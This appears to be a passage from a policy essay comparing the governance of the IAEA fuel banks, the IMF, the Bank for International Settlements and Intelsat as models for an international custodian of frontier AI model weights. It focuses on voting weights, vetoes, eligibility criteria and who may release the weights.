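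The definition of a qualifying disruption also matters. Angarsk covers only disruptions unrelated to "technical or commercial considerations". Under the same rule, a producer that cut off a model because of a flaw in its safeguards could call that a technical reason, and the custodian's head would have to rule on the producer's motives. The later criteria for the IAEA bank refer to "exceptional circumstances" that affect availability or transfer. This wording suits a custodian better because it depends on whether supply has stopped and much less on why.

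### Whom the criteria exclude

The fourth criterion gives the Board back some influence over supply, because a state becomes ineligible as soon as the Board is considering a safeguards issue, even if it never finds a breach. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, regards the Board's role as a protection, since a majority of the 35 members could reject a spurious accusation. But the accused state then needs a majority to clear itself, and it can't get fuel while the Board deliberates. If a custodian copied this rule, a producer could accuse a recipient of leaking weights and then prolong the inquiry. The custodian's charter could instead disqualify a state only after its board had found a breach, preferably by a supermajority.

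Iran was the obvious state to fail this test, because the Board had its nuclear programme under consideration. Iran's delegate called the bank "a new problem". The requirement for comprehensive safeguards excludes India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the non-proliferation treaty. It also excludes the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, most of which are major suppliers anyway.

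The eligibility criteria changed during the negotiations. The draft of May 2009 would have let in India and Pakistan, because it required safeguards only on the uranium supplied. Goldschmidt wanted tougher rules, including an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The Board added a requirement for comprehensive safeguards but not for an Additional Protocol. In Harvey's account, sceptical Board members used their influence to limit the conditions to what the treaty already required of its parties. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, another grouping of mainly developing countries, held only 14 of the 35 seats, too few to block an ordinary decision. But the suppliers had little to gain from conditions that would put these countries off, because they hoped the countries would rely on the bank instead of enriching uranium themselves.

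### Angarsk depends on Russia's cooperation

At Angarsk the Director General also decides, but the uranium belongs to Russia and is stored in a Russian warehouse. Once the Director General notifies the Russian government, it must ship the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. There the IAEA takes ownership and immediately transfers the uranium to the state that has bought it at the market price. Russia promised in advance to issue every export licence the shipment needs.

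Harvey's *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* quotes Russia's ambassador to the IAEA as saying in 2009 that "no one can interfere with this process". This is true of the decision to supply fuel, but Russia could still refuse to ship it. The agreement, which Yudin's volume reprints, leaves disputes to consultations between Russia and the IAEA, so the Agency could do little except complain if Russia refused. Either side can also end the agreement with a year's notice.

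The comparable arrangement for AI would be a producer's promise to hand over weights from its own servers when the custodian asked. This would be cheap to set up and easy for the producer to accept, but it would offer little protection in a dispute with that producer. A copy in a vault abroad would be much safer.

Physical possession of the uranium does not guarantee that the IAEA can supply it freely. Some supplier states wanted the Agency to ask for their consent before passing on their uranium, a condition officials call a "flag". The Agency's staff objected that flags would make the guarantee less than credible and insisted on buying uranium without them. A company that deposited weights under a licence requiring its consent to each release would likewise have a veto that did not appear in the voting rules. Kazakhstan is also landlocked, and the rail route to St Petersburg crosses thousands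 of kilometres of Russia. In 2015 the IAEA signed an agreement that requires Russia to let the uranium through. Rauf writes that another route under consideration led to Shanghai. That route would have relied on China, which is also a supplier state.

Russia's advance promise of export licences is still worth copying. Britain proposed a similar "enrichment bond", which the Board approved in March 2011. Under the bond, a supplier government binds itself to license an export if the Director General certifies that the customer has met the conditions. Harvey concedes that no court could punish a government for breaking such a promise, but the government could be accused of acting for purely political reasons. The US government could likewise license a deposit of weights and their later release in a single decision. It could still refuse at the start, but a recipient would not have to wait for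 a second licence during a crisis.

### Nobody has used the IAEA bank

The IAEA bank has held 90 tonnes of uranium since 2019. The plant that stores it says no state has ever asked for any, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that the bank was still in service in September 2025, when an IAEA team reviewed its safety. No state had signed a supply agreement for the Angarsk reserve by March 2010, and nobody seems to have reported a withdrawal since.

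The IAEA designed its bank for rare use, so disuse does not mean that it has failed. But without a case to judge by, nobody knows how quickly a Director General would decide under pressure from a major supplier, or whether Russia would honour a request it disliked. The banks may have discouraged suppliers from cutting off fuel, or no supplier may have intended to. Enrichment plants can produce more than the world's reactors need, so a customer that loses one supplier can usually find another. John Ritch, a former American ambassador to the IAEA, doubted that the bank would ever have a customer. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010), he said that nobody had explained why governments would deny fuel to a state that met its commitments and then supply it through the IAEA.

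This objection is weaker for AI, because the order of June 2026 cut off states that had broken no commitment, and there were few other suppliers of comparable models. The time pressure is also greater, since a model becomes outdated in months, whereas low-enriched uranium keeps for many years and a reactor runs for a year or more on one load. The Group of 77 objected that low-enriched uranium is useless until it is made into fuel, so the bank assures supply only if a fuel plant agrees to make it. The same objection applies to weights, which a state cannot use without chips.

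### Who chooses the official?

For a recipient, having an official release the weights on agreed criteria can matter more than who sits on the board. If the board does not vote on releases, a producer cannot use a blocking minority to stop them. Influence then depends on who writes the criteria and who chooses the official. At the IAEA, the Board approved the criteria and helps to choose the Director General. An official hoping for a second term would have a reason not to offend the board, so a custodian could limit the official to one term.

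The official could also be slow. The IAEA's published procedure sets no deadline for the Director General's decision and includes no appeal against it. A custodian's charter could set a deadline of a few days, after which release would go ahead unless the board voted to stop it.

Delegation also weakens oversight. Rauf complained in 2015 that the Agency's staff had withheld detailed financial plans for the bank from the Board, citing the confidentiality of procurement, and that the Board had not insisted on seeing them. The bank was about to make the largest purchase in the Agency's history, costing at least $130 million. Rauf thought the donors should demand full disclosure because they were paying. The Group of 77 wanted donors to have no part in the bank's decisions. The founders of the International Monetary Fund had gone much further than Rauf proposed and tied votes to financial contributions.

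## The IMF: votes in proportion to quotas

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to states that are struggling to pay for imports or repay foreign debts. All 191 members pay into it, but richer members supply most of the money and poorer ones do most of the borrowing. Similarly, a few producers would supply a custodian for AI weights, and many recipients would rely on it. If the custodian tied votes to contributions, as the IMF does, it could count models, chips or money as contributions.

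### Quotas and basic votes

A member's quota is the amount it must contribute to the IMF. According to the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023), the quota also affects the member's votes, how much it can borrow, and its share of any new special drawing rights (SDRs). The IMF creates SDRs as a reserve asset and keeps its accounts in them. In December 2023, one SDR was worth about $1.34.

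The states most likely to need a loan have small quotas, so they have few votes and can borrow less. A custodian would have no reason to copy the link between contributions and access. It could weight votes by contribution and still promise every recipient the same models.

Each member has one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*). Its quota accounts for 3,007 of these votes, so the other 1,452 are basic votes. Basic votes make up a third of Ethiopia's votes but less than 0.2 percent of the United States' votes. Because of them, Ethiopia has 0.09 percent of all votes with 0.06 percent of all quotas.

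Basic votes were about 11 percent of the total when the IMF began. Quotas grew while the number of basic votes per member stayed the same, and by the 2000s the share had fallen to about 2 percent. A reform agreed in 2008 tripled basic votes and fixed them at about 5.5 percent of the total, so that they grow with the quotas. A custodian's charter should likewise define any votes that members hold equally as a share of the total, because producers' deposits would grow quickly.

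The 2008 reform also produced the formula that the IMF still uses to calculate what each member's quota ought to be:

calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the member's share of the world total. GDP is a blend, 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries. Openness is the member's trade and other current payments to and from other countries. Variability is how much its foreign income and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency and similar assets. The exponent slightly favours small members. If one member's weighted sum is 200 times another's, its calculated quota is only about 153 times as large. The IMF then scales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

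The quota formula includes variability partly because a state with unstable income is more likely to need a loan, so the formula gives some weight to need as well as to ability to pay. A custodian's formula could likewise count how heavily a state depends on foreign models, but dependence would need far more weight than the 15 percent the IMF gives variability for this to matter.

The formula only guides quota decisions. The IMF updates the data every year, most recently in IMF (2025) with figures through 2023, but quotas change only when the members agree. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) notes that actual and calculated shares still differ substantially.

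### Who casts the votes

The table gives approximate current shares. The vote shares follow from the quotas and basic votes and are close to those in the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017), which lists the United States at 16.53 percent.

| Member | Percent of quotas | Percent of votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 16.5 |
| Japan | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| China | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Germany | 5.6 | 5.3 |
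| France | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Netherlands | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Ethiopia | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Every member has a seat on the Board of Governors, which normally meets once a year. An Executive Board of 25 directors meets several times a week and approves loans. The United States, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom each have their own director, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2022). Most other members belong to a constituency, a group of states that elects one director.

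A director must cast all of a constituency's votes the same way. In 2017 one constituency included Armenia, with 2,752 votes, and Belgium, with 65,571. If Armenia disagreed with its director, it could say so, but its votes would still be cast with the rest. The Netherlands also belongs to this constituency. On a custodian's board with the same rule, a supply-chain state could cast the votes of recipients that disagreed with it.

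### Simple majorities for loans, 85 percent for the rules

The IMF requires a larger majority for some decisions than for others.

| Majority needed | Examples | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | Approving a loan; barring a member from borrowing; choosing the Managing Director | Half of the votes cast |
| 70 percent of all votes | Suspending a member's voting rights | More than 30 percent |
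| 85 percent of all votes | Changing quotas; expelling a member; amending the charter | More than 15 percent |

The United States can alone block a change in quotas, because all the other members together hold about 83.5 percent of the vote. No other single member can do this, but Japan, China and Germany could together, with about 17.5 percent.

But the United States, the IMF's largest contributor, has no such veto over individual loans, only over the rules. To stop a loan, it would need allies with another third of the votes, and even the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, has only about 41 percent. A producer could accept a similar arrangement in a custodian, with a veto over the charter but not over release.

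### Why 16.5 percent of the votes can be worth more

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a decision needs 51. There are three winning combinations.

| Members voting yes | Total votes | Members whose votes are decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Only the member with 50 |

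A member is decisive when a proposal passes with its votes and would fail without them. The table has five such cases, three for the largest member and one for each of the others. A member's Banzhaf index is its share of these cases, so the three members score 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with one, because each can win only with the largest member's support.

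The index works the same way for 191 members, though there are far too many combinations to list. By a rough calculation from current vote shares, the United States scores about a quarter on decisions by simple majority. This is well above its 16.5 percent of the votes because the remaining votes are spread among many members and partly cancel out.

Under the 85 percent rule, if every member were equally likely to vote yes or no, fewer than one in a thousand combinations of votes would pass a proposal. The United States could block almost anything but would rarely get anything passed. A published study using 1999 voting weights also found that the rule severely limited the IMF's ability to act, while American power over ordinary decisions was much greater than the country's 17 percent of the votes. The study recommended simple majorities for all decisions and argued that the United States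 would gain from this if it wanted to get its own policies adopted.

That recommendation makes less sense for a state that mainly wants to prevent change. A producer content with the status quo loses little if the board can't act. For the same reason, recipients should care more about what happens when nothing passes than about their scores on an index.

*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) also applies a measure of power that counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members. It finds that only 77 of 188 countries have any power, and that six countries have 66 percent of it. The other 111 score zero because they have too few votes to be part of any of these coalitions.

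All these figures depend only on the rules. The Banzhaf index assumes that the United States is as likely to agree with Iran as with Canada. Real members have allies, so a recipient can't use an index to predict how a board would vote on its case.

### Do the largest shareholders influence loans?

Because no member has a formal veto over loans, the IMF is a good place to look for influence that does not come from votes, and several researchers have found such influence there.

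Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 members hold temporary seats for two-year terms, during which the IMF's major shareholders may want their votes. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) compared nearly 200 countries between 1951 and 2004 and found that states were more likely to be in an IMF programme while they held a temporary seat, even after allowing for economic and political differences.

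The same three researchers later examined the conditions that the IMF attaches to its loans, such as spending cuts, in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015). Their data covered up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries from 1992 to 2008. Council members received about 30 percent fewer conditions.

This is fairly good evidence because some regions take turns on the Council, so a state's turn often has little to do with its economy. But the researchers did not observe any government asking for a favour. States that win a contested seat may also differ from those that lose in ways the researchers did not measure. The number of conditions is a crude measure, since one hard condition can matter more than several easy ones.

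In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Stone (2004) used monthly data on African countries in the 1990s to study how long the IMF suspended lending when a borrower broke its loan conditions. Countries with stronger ties to powerful donors, such as those that received more American aid, tended to face less rigorous enforcement. However, these ties measure donor pressure only indirectly, and African borrowers in the 1990s may not be typical.

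Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) offers an explanation that fits both findings. In ordinary times the IMF follows its formal rules, which give other members a real say. When a case matters enough to the United States, it uses informal means, such as its access to the IMF's management before a proposal reaches the board. The other members tolerate this as long as it is rare, because they want the United States to stay involved.

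If he is right, a custodian would be most vulnerable to informal control when a recipient most needed its help. A producer has little reason to interfere with routine business, but it would care a lot about a release that undid its own cut-off. The studies mostly found favours for useful states rather than punishment of others, which is some comfort, but a recipient would not want its access to depend on whether a producer needed its vote at the UN that year. Fixed criteria like those of the IAEA fuel bank leave less room for such favours than case-by-case decisions.

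### The United States can block the loss of its own veto

The IMF has to review its quotas at least every five years. In theory this keeps votes in line with the world economy, but changing quota shares takes 85 percent of the votes, and a member's quota can't change without its consent.

*A Challenging Imperative*, by Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, calculates the effect of applying the IMF's current formula strictly to all quotas. The American vote share would fall to 13.99 percent, ending the US veto, and China's would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent. The paper considers both changes politically unfeasible. Many of the poorest countries would also lose vote share because their economies have grown slowly, so they can't simply demand that the IMF follow its formula. Raising basic votes would help most developing countries but reduce China's share.

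The last reform that changed relative shares dates from 2010. It doubled total quotas and raised China's share from about 4 to 6.4 percent, though Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reform of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, judge that the overall distribution changed little. The quota increase needed the consent of members holding only 70 percent of the quotas. But the governors had tied it to charter amendments that needed 85 percent, so it could not go ahead without the United States. Congress took five years to approve the reform, which came into force in January 2016.

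In December 2023 the Board of Governors approved another quota increase, of 50 percent. Because the members could not agree on a new formula, every quota was to grow by the same proportion, which would leave the shares unchanged. Governors with 92.86 percent of the votes were in favour. They must have included the American governor, because all the others together have less than 84 percent.

As far as the public record shows, the increase hasn't taken effect. It needs written consent from members with 85 percent of the quotas, and many governments need their legislatures' approval first. The Executive Board extended the original deadline of November 2024 four times, by six months each time. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025) records that 109 members with 70.22 percent of the quotas had consented by the end of April 2025. Another 23 members had consented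 by 29 October, but most were small and the total rose only to 72.78 percent, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025).

The United States was not among them. Even if every other member had consented, the total would have been less than 83 percent. The latest extension ran to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that a month before that date, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to get the increase through Congress, while he maintained that the IMF had enough money.

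So an American veto can come from Congress as well as the executive branch, and Congress can block a measure simply by not acting on it. If a custodian's charter made each new deposit depend on ratification at home, a producer could vote for the deposit in public and never deliver it. An advance licence like Britain's enrichment bond would reduce this risk, if the producer had to grant it before receiving its votes.

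The governors had also asked the Executive Board to develop, by June 2025, possible approaches to changing the shares. A list of eight general principles, named after the Saudi town of Diriyah, followed in April 2026. Under these principles, quotas should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, while protecting the poorest members and avoiding "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review (IMF, 2026). The list contains no new formula, target or date. Two of its aims are also in tension, since China's share could not come close to its economic weight in one review without a large change.

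Such slow adjustment would do more harm with AI. Shares that lag a decade behind the world economy are unfair, but they still bear some relation to it. A custodian that took 13 years to revise its shares might be giving most of its votes to states whose companies had stopped building frontier models. Recalculating the shares automatically every year would avoid this, provided the charter fixed the formula and nobody had to approve the results.

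### The case for giving contributors control

Defenders of quota voting argue that states won't put large sums at risk if others can decide how to spend them. If borrowers controlled the IMF, they might lend to one another on easy terms until the contributors stopped paying. The quota system has at least attracted members and money. The United States, China and nearly every other state belong to the IMF, and its quotas came to about $640 billion at the end of 2023.

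This argument is stronger for AI in one way, because the IMF expects borrowers to repay, while a custodian can't recover weights once a recipient has copied them. But a depositor can still use its model, unlike a lender, which gives up the use of its money. Security rules and payment for use could also ease some of a producer's worries about theft and lost business without giving it more votes.

Defenders also point out that the IMF usually decides by consensus, so small members have more influence than their votes alone would give them. An episode from October 2026 gives this some support. The United States wanted the IMF's steering committee to replace "artificial intelligence" in its statement with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name. The final text used neither term, referring instead to "advanced intelligence technologies", and the committee's chair said all members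 had agreed to the language, according to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks* (2026).

Ethiopia would be unlikely to get the same result. Consensus reduces the effect of weighted votes but does not remove it, because members negotiate knowing who would win a vote. A state with 16.5 percent of the votes can hold out longer than one with 0.09 percent.

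### What quota voting would do to a custodian

Under the IMF's actual vote shares, the United States and China would together have about 22.6 percent of the votes, far too few to block a release that needed a simple majority. But IMF shares depend mainly on the size of economies, and AI is much more concentrated than the world economy. If votes followed computing capacity, the United States would have about three quarters of them and could pass or block any ordinary decision alone.

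Basic votes could correct this only if they made up a large share of all votes. In a custodian with 100 members, that share would have to exceed one third to bring the American share below half, and four fifths to bring it below 15 percent. At four fifths, the system would be close to one vote per state. A simpler solution would be to cap any single member's share, perhaps with a lower cap on the two producers combined.

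If a custodian allotted votes as the IMF does, recipients could not be sure of winning a vote for release. Emerging and developing countries, including China, India and Russia, have less than half of the IMF's votes. Expelling a borrower takes 85 percent of the votes and suspending its voting rights takes 70 percent, but a simple majority can refuse it a loan or bar it from borrowing. A custodian's recipients would want the strongest protection to apply to their access to the weights.

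When IMF members fail to approve new quotas, the old ones stay in force and lending continues. The IMF has covered most of the gap by extending its loans from member governments, and in October 2025 its lending capacity was temporarily down by only about 2 percent. Deadlock does more harm to a borrower when it concerns that borrower's own case. Venezuela lost access to its SDRs in 2019 because members disagreed over who its government was. *The IMF Counted Votes on Venezuela. Britain Uses a Different Rule* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the country regained access to billions of dollars only after a poll of the members in April 2026. A custodian would need a rule for deciding who may request a release on behalf of a state with two rival governments. Otherwise, a producer could block one government's request by recognising the other.

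Recipients could easily assemble the 15 percent of votes needed to block a charter amendment that hurt them, but the United States could also block any that helped them. Recipients have less protection in the choice of Managing Director, which takes only a simple majority. Under an unwritten arrangement between the United States and Europe, every Managing Director so far has been European. The Diriyah principles call for an open selection based on merit, which the IMF has promised before.

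Producers would be more willing to join a custodian with quota voting than one that gave each of them a single vote among dozens. But the IMF's largest contributor accepted 16.5 percent of the votes and no veto over loans. Recipients could reasonably offer a producer the same terms and refuse it a majority of the votes, even if it had a near-monopoly on AI.

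## The Bank for International Settlements: permanent seats for founding central banks

A producer that could not get a majority of the votes might ask for a permanent seat instead. Six central banks have such seats at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The BIS is a bank for central banks. It holds part of their money and gold, so it resembles a custodian more than the IMF does.

Five European powers and Japan agreed with Switzerland to set up the BIS in 1930, mainly to handle the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. Germany stopped paying within a few years, but the allocation of Board seats stayed almost unchanged until 2019.

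### Who sits on the Board

The BIS has 63 member central banks and a Board of up to 18 directors. Its website currently lists all 18 seats as filled.

| How the director gets the seat | Seats | Central banks |
|---|---|---|
| By right, as governor | 6 | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom, United States |
| Joint appointment by those six | 1 | United States (Federal Reserve Bank of New York) |
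| Election by the Board | 11 | Brazil, Canada, China, India, Japan, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, European Central Bank |

Eight of the 18 directors come from European institutions. Africa and Southeast Asia have nine member central banks between them and no director.

Each director has one vote. The Statutes, reproduced in the BIS's *Textes fondamentaux* (2019), require only a simple majority of those present or represented for most decisions, and the chair breaks ties. But electing a director takes two thirds of the whole Board, or 12 votes out of 18. If only the six governors objected to a candidate, the other 12 directors would have exactly enough votes to elect the candidate. But with the director they appoint jointly, the six governors have seven votes, which is enough to block an election.

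Changes to the bank's capital or its Statutes also need a two-thirds vote of the Board, and at least four of the six governors must be in favour. Any three governors can therefore block such a change, even if the other 15 directors support it.

The members also vote as shareholders at general meetings, where a central bank's votes depend on how many shares its country originally subscribed. The general meeting approves the accounts and the dividend, and votes on the Board's proposals to amend the Statutes, change the capital or close the bank. The meeting does not choose the directors, so a central bank can't use its shares to get onto the Board. If the BIS issues new shares, the six founding central banks have a right to at least 55 percent of them.

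Private investors owned some of the BIS's shares until 2001, when the bank bought them out for 16,000 Swiss francs a share. These investors received dividends but had no votes. A custodian could likewise pay AI companies part of its fees in return for depositing their weights, without giving them a say over the weights' release.

### The founders gave up five seats

Before 2019, each of the six governors could appoint a second director from the same country, so the founders had 12 seats on a Board of up to 21. The other nine were elected. In 2006, the European Central Bank and the central banks of China and Mexico took three of these nine seats. This was the first enlargement of the Board since 1994, according to Investment Executive's *BIS elects three new board members*, although membership had grown from 36 to 55 central banks in the previous ten years.

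| | Before 2019 | Since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors with a seat by right | 6 | 6 |
| Directors the six can appoint | 6 | 1 |
| Elected directors | 9 | 11 |
| Maximum size of the Board | 21 | 18 |
| Founders' share of a full Board | 57% | 39% |

The IAEA Board made a similar shift in its first 16 years. At the BIS it took almost nine decades.

The *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) gives special protection to 12 articles of the BIS's Statutes, including the one on the Board's composition. Two thirds of the Board and a majority of the general meeting must approve any change to these articles, and Switzerland must then pass a law. Switzerland promised in 1930 not to pass such a law without the agreement of the other governments that had signed the founding treaty.

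Shareholders approved the new rules in November 2016. The BIS (2017) announced that the governments of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and Switzerland had agreed by May 2017. The US government had no say at this stage because it never signed the treaty. A group of private American banks had taken part in the founding instead. Japan did sign, but renounced its rights under the peace treaty after the Second World War, so its governor, unlike Belgium's, now needs the Board's votes to get a seat. Germany and Italy also lost the war but kept their permanent seats.

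Jens Weidmann, who chaired the Board at the time, called the reform a "historic achievement". Only two earlier amendments, in 1969 and 1975, had needed the governments' approval. Central Banking's *BIS rewrites statutes to boost board diversity* reported that the reform reduced the influence of the European directors. The founders lost their majority, but they gave up less than the number of seats suggests, because they kept all six permanent seats and, if they vote together, a veto over who joins them on the Board.

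The reform took effect a little over two years after the shareholders' vote, whereas the IAEA's 1999 amendment still needs dozens more states to accept it. Getting consent from six governments is much quicker, provided that none of them refuses. A custodian's founders should also choose its host state carefully, because a host with Switzerland's role could block changes to the charter without being a producer or having a seat on the board.

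The Board also chooses the bank's leaders. Every chair since 1935 has been European except Guillermo Ortiz of Mexico, who served for ten months in 2009. The chair proposes a General Manager to run the bank, and the Board appoints that person by a simple majority. The Board will soon have to appoint a new one, because the current General Manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, is leaving to become president of the European Central Bank (Blackburn, 2026, *De Cos to take over as ECB president*).

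### Russia loses access in 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and several other governments banned most dealings with Russia's central bank. Economists were unsure whether these sanctions covered Russia's accounts at the BIS, according to *Russia suspended from Bank for International Settlements*, a report republished by RegTech Africa.

On 10 March the BIS announced that it had suspended the Russian central bank from all its services, meetings and other activities. A spokeswoman said the BIS was following international sanctions "as applicable" and would not help anyone get around them (Al Arabiya, *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia*, 2022). The National Bank of Ukraine said in *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank's Access to BIS Services* that it had asked for the suspension.

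The BIS does not seem to have published a vote, a legal opinion or the article of the Statutes it relied on. The words "as applicable" leave it unclear whether the law required the suspension or the bank's leaders chose it. Russia is still formally a member.

All six governments whose central banks have permanent seats had imposed sanctions, so the decision suited the founders. But an entirely elected Board might well have made the same decision. On today's Board, 13 of the 18 directors come from places that sanctioned Russia's central bank. The other five come from Brazil, China, India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, which did not.

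The BIS would also have found it hard to keep serving Russia if it had wanted to. Before it carries out an operation in any currency, it must give that currency's central bank a chance to object, and an objection stops the operation. The US Federal Reserve could therefore have blocked transactions in dollars, whatever the BIS Board thought. A custodian with this rule would have to ask the producer's permission each time it ran a model for a recipient.

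A custodian should copy this rule's limit, though. Once the BIS has placed money in a market without objection, it can withdraw it without asking, unless the central bank set a condition at the start. This settles consent in advance, as Britain's enrichment bond does.

The Charter also protects deposits from government seizure "in time of peace and in time of war", but the BIS can still refuse to serve a customer. An AI custodian could likewise keep model weights perfectly secure and still refuse to provide them to a recipient.

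Many recipient states would probably accept suspending a country that had invaded its neighbour, but they should worry more about the standard the BIS applied. It followed sanctions on Russia imposed by individual governments and the EU. The UN Security Council had imposed none, because Russia can veto them there. If a custodian did the same, a producer could impose sanctions on a recipient and rely on the custodian to complete the cut-off. It would be safer for the custodian to recognise only Security Council sanctions, which the United States and China can each veto, or a breach that its own board had found.

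### The withdrawal from mBridge in 2024

mBridge is a system for making payments between countries in digital currencies issued by central banks. The BIS launched the project in 2021 with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, and Saudi Arabia's joined in June 2024. By then the system could handle real payments, according to the BIS project page. The French and Italian central banks were among the observers.

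On 31 October 2024 Agustín Carstens, then General Manager, announced at a conference in Madrid that the BIS was leaving Project mBridge, a cross-border payments platform. He had been asked whether the BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia and China, could use mBridge to avoid sanctions, and he rejected the idea. He said that the partners could continue by themselves, and that the BIS's departure was not due to failure or "political considerations", as quoted in Zawya's *BIS to leave cross-border payments platform Project mBridge*. Kitco's *BIS withdraws from Project mBridge after BRICS lauded its potential* (2024) reports that the BIS had "graduated out".

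The timing made others suspicious. Bloomberg Law's *BIS Steps Back From Digital Payment Project Touted by Putin* (2024) pointed out that Russia's president had recently identified the technology as a way around sanctions. Gallucci (2024) attributes the exit to geopolitical pressure and quotes Carstens telling another meeting that month that "we cannot operate with countries that are subject to sanctions". The quotation is good evidence of the bank's policy, but it doesn't establish why the BIS left, because Russia was not one of mBridge's partners.

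The official explanation has some support, since the BIS often develops a prototype and then hands it over. The Dutch central bank, for example, is putting into use a data platform for crypto markets that began as a BIS project. But the BIS has continued to work on Agorá, another cross-border payment project, whose seven central banks do not include China's. Agorá started only in 2024, so it may have been less ready to hand over. Outsiders cannot rule out political pressure on this evidence, though nobody has documented any.

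The partners could at least carry on without the BIS, because they had the technology, and China had supplied the most important part. A recipient that depended on a custodian's machines would lack the technology to continue. The custodian's charter should therefore require a public board vote and several months' notice before the custodian ends a service, and let recipients obtain copies of the weights during the notice period.

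Both cases raise the question of whom the directors work for. In the BIS's *Review of the Governance of the Bank for International Settlements* (2004), three outside experts noted that a director's country might have political interests that conflicted with the bank's objectives. The code of conduct at the time resolved such conflicts in favour of the director's home central bank and did not require directors to withdraw from decisions in which their own institutions had an interest. On a custodian's board, a similar code would let a producer's director vote on whether that producer had cut somebody off.

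### Would depositors leave if they distrusted the board?

The best argument for the BIS's arrangement is that central banks continue to deposit money there. The BIS's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) reports about 200 customers and total deposits of 428 billion SDRs, or well over $500 billion, at the end of March 2026. Currency deposits had reached a record three months earlier, almost four years after Russia's suspension. About 60 percent of them came from Asia and the Pacific, which has four directors, and 8 percent came from Europe, which has eight.

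These customers evidently trust the bank without controlling its Board. A stable group of experienced central bankers may be part of the attraction, since depositors want assurance that the bank will be run much the same way next year. In his foreword to the report, Hernández de Cos writes that members trust the bank's services. He has an interest in saying so, but the deposits support his claim.

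It is hard to credit the permanent seats for central banks' willingness to keep reserves at the BIS, because the BIS also offers competitive returns, legal immunity and a large cushion of capital, and would still have these with an elected Board. Its customers can also spread their reserves among other banks and government bonds, so they need to trust it with only part of their money. But a recipient state might have no other source of a frontier model.

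Recipients also differ from the BIS's depositors, who want their own assets back, because a recipient wants a copy of something that a producer deposited. The BIS figures are therefore more relevant to producers, and they suggest that a depositor may accept a small say in a well-run institution. But a central bank can withdraw its money if it loses confidence, while a producer could not withdraw weights once they are released.

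### Seats with an expiry date

Belgium's permanent seat made some sense in 1930, when the BIS dealt with German reparations and Belgium was one of the main countries owed them. China and India now have far larger economies than Belgium, but their governors need 12 votes to get onto the Board and normally have to seek re-election after three years. The IAEA's criterion of technical advancement can move a seat when technology changes, even if the Board applies it imperfectly. The BIS's list of permanent members can change only if the rule itself is changed, and, as with the US veto at the IMF, those who benefit from the rule must agree to that.

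A list of permanent members could go out of date much sooner in AI than in central banking. If a custodian's charter named the United States and China as permanent members, and a company in a third country built the best model five years later, that country would have to ask for a seat. The two permanent members would have little reason to share their position.

A charter could prevent this by having the founders' seats expire after, say, ten years unless two thirds of all the members voted to renew them. The founders would still get the assured place they wanted when they joined, but the other members could end it without their permission. A producer that expected to stay ahead should not mind much, because the members would want to keep it on the board. If it refused to join without a permanent seat, recipients would learn something about how it expected to use the seat.

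## Intelsat: votes in proportion to use

Intelsat built and ran the first global satellite network, which carried telephone calls and television between continents. At first the United States had a majority of the votes, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites, but in 1964 the United States agreed to a date for renegotiating its control. New rules in 1973 limited every member to 40 percent of the votes on the board and gave COMSAT six years to hand over management.

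In 1964 the United States was the only country that had launched a communications satellite, a lead much like the one AI producers have now. The US State Department, in its *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), expected European governments to need several years to launch one on their own rockets and many years to build a competing network.

### Votes by telephone traffic

Each Intelsat member paid a percentage of the cost of the satellites, called its quota, and had the same percentage of the votes. The negotiators based quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original quotas.

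| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| 15 European members together | 30.5 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

Forethought gives the American figure as 60.1, probably because somebody swapped two digits.

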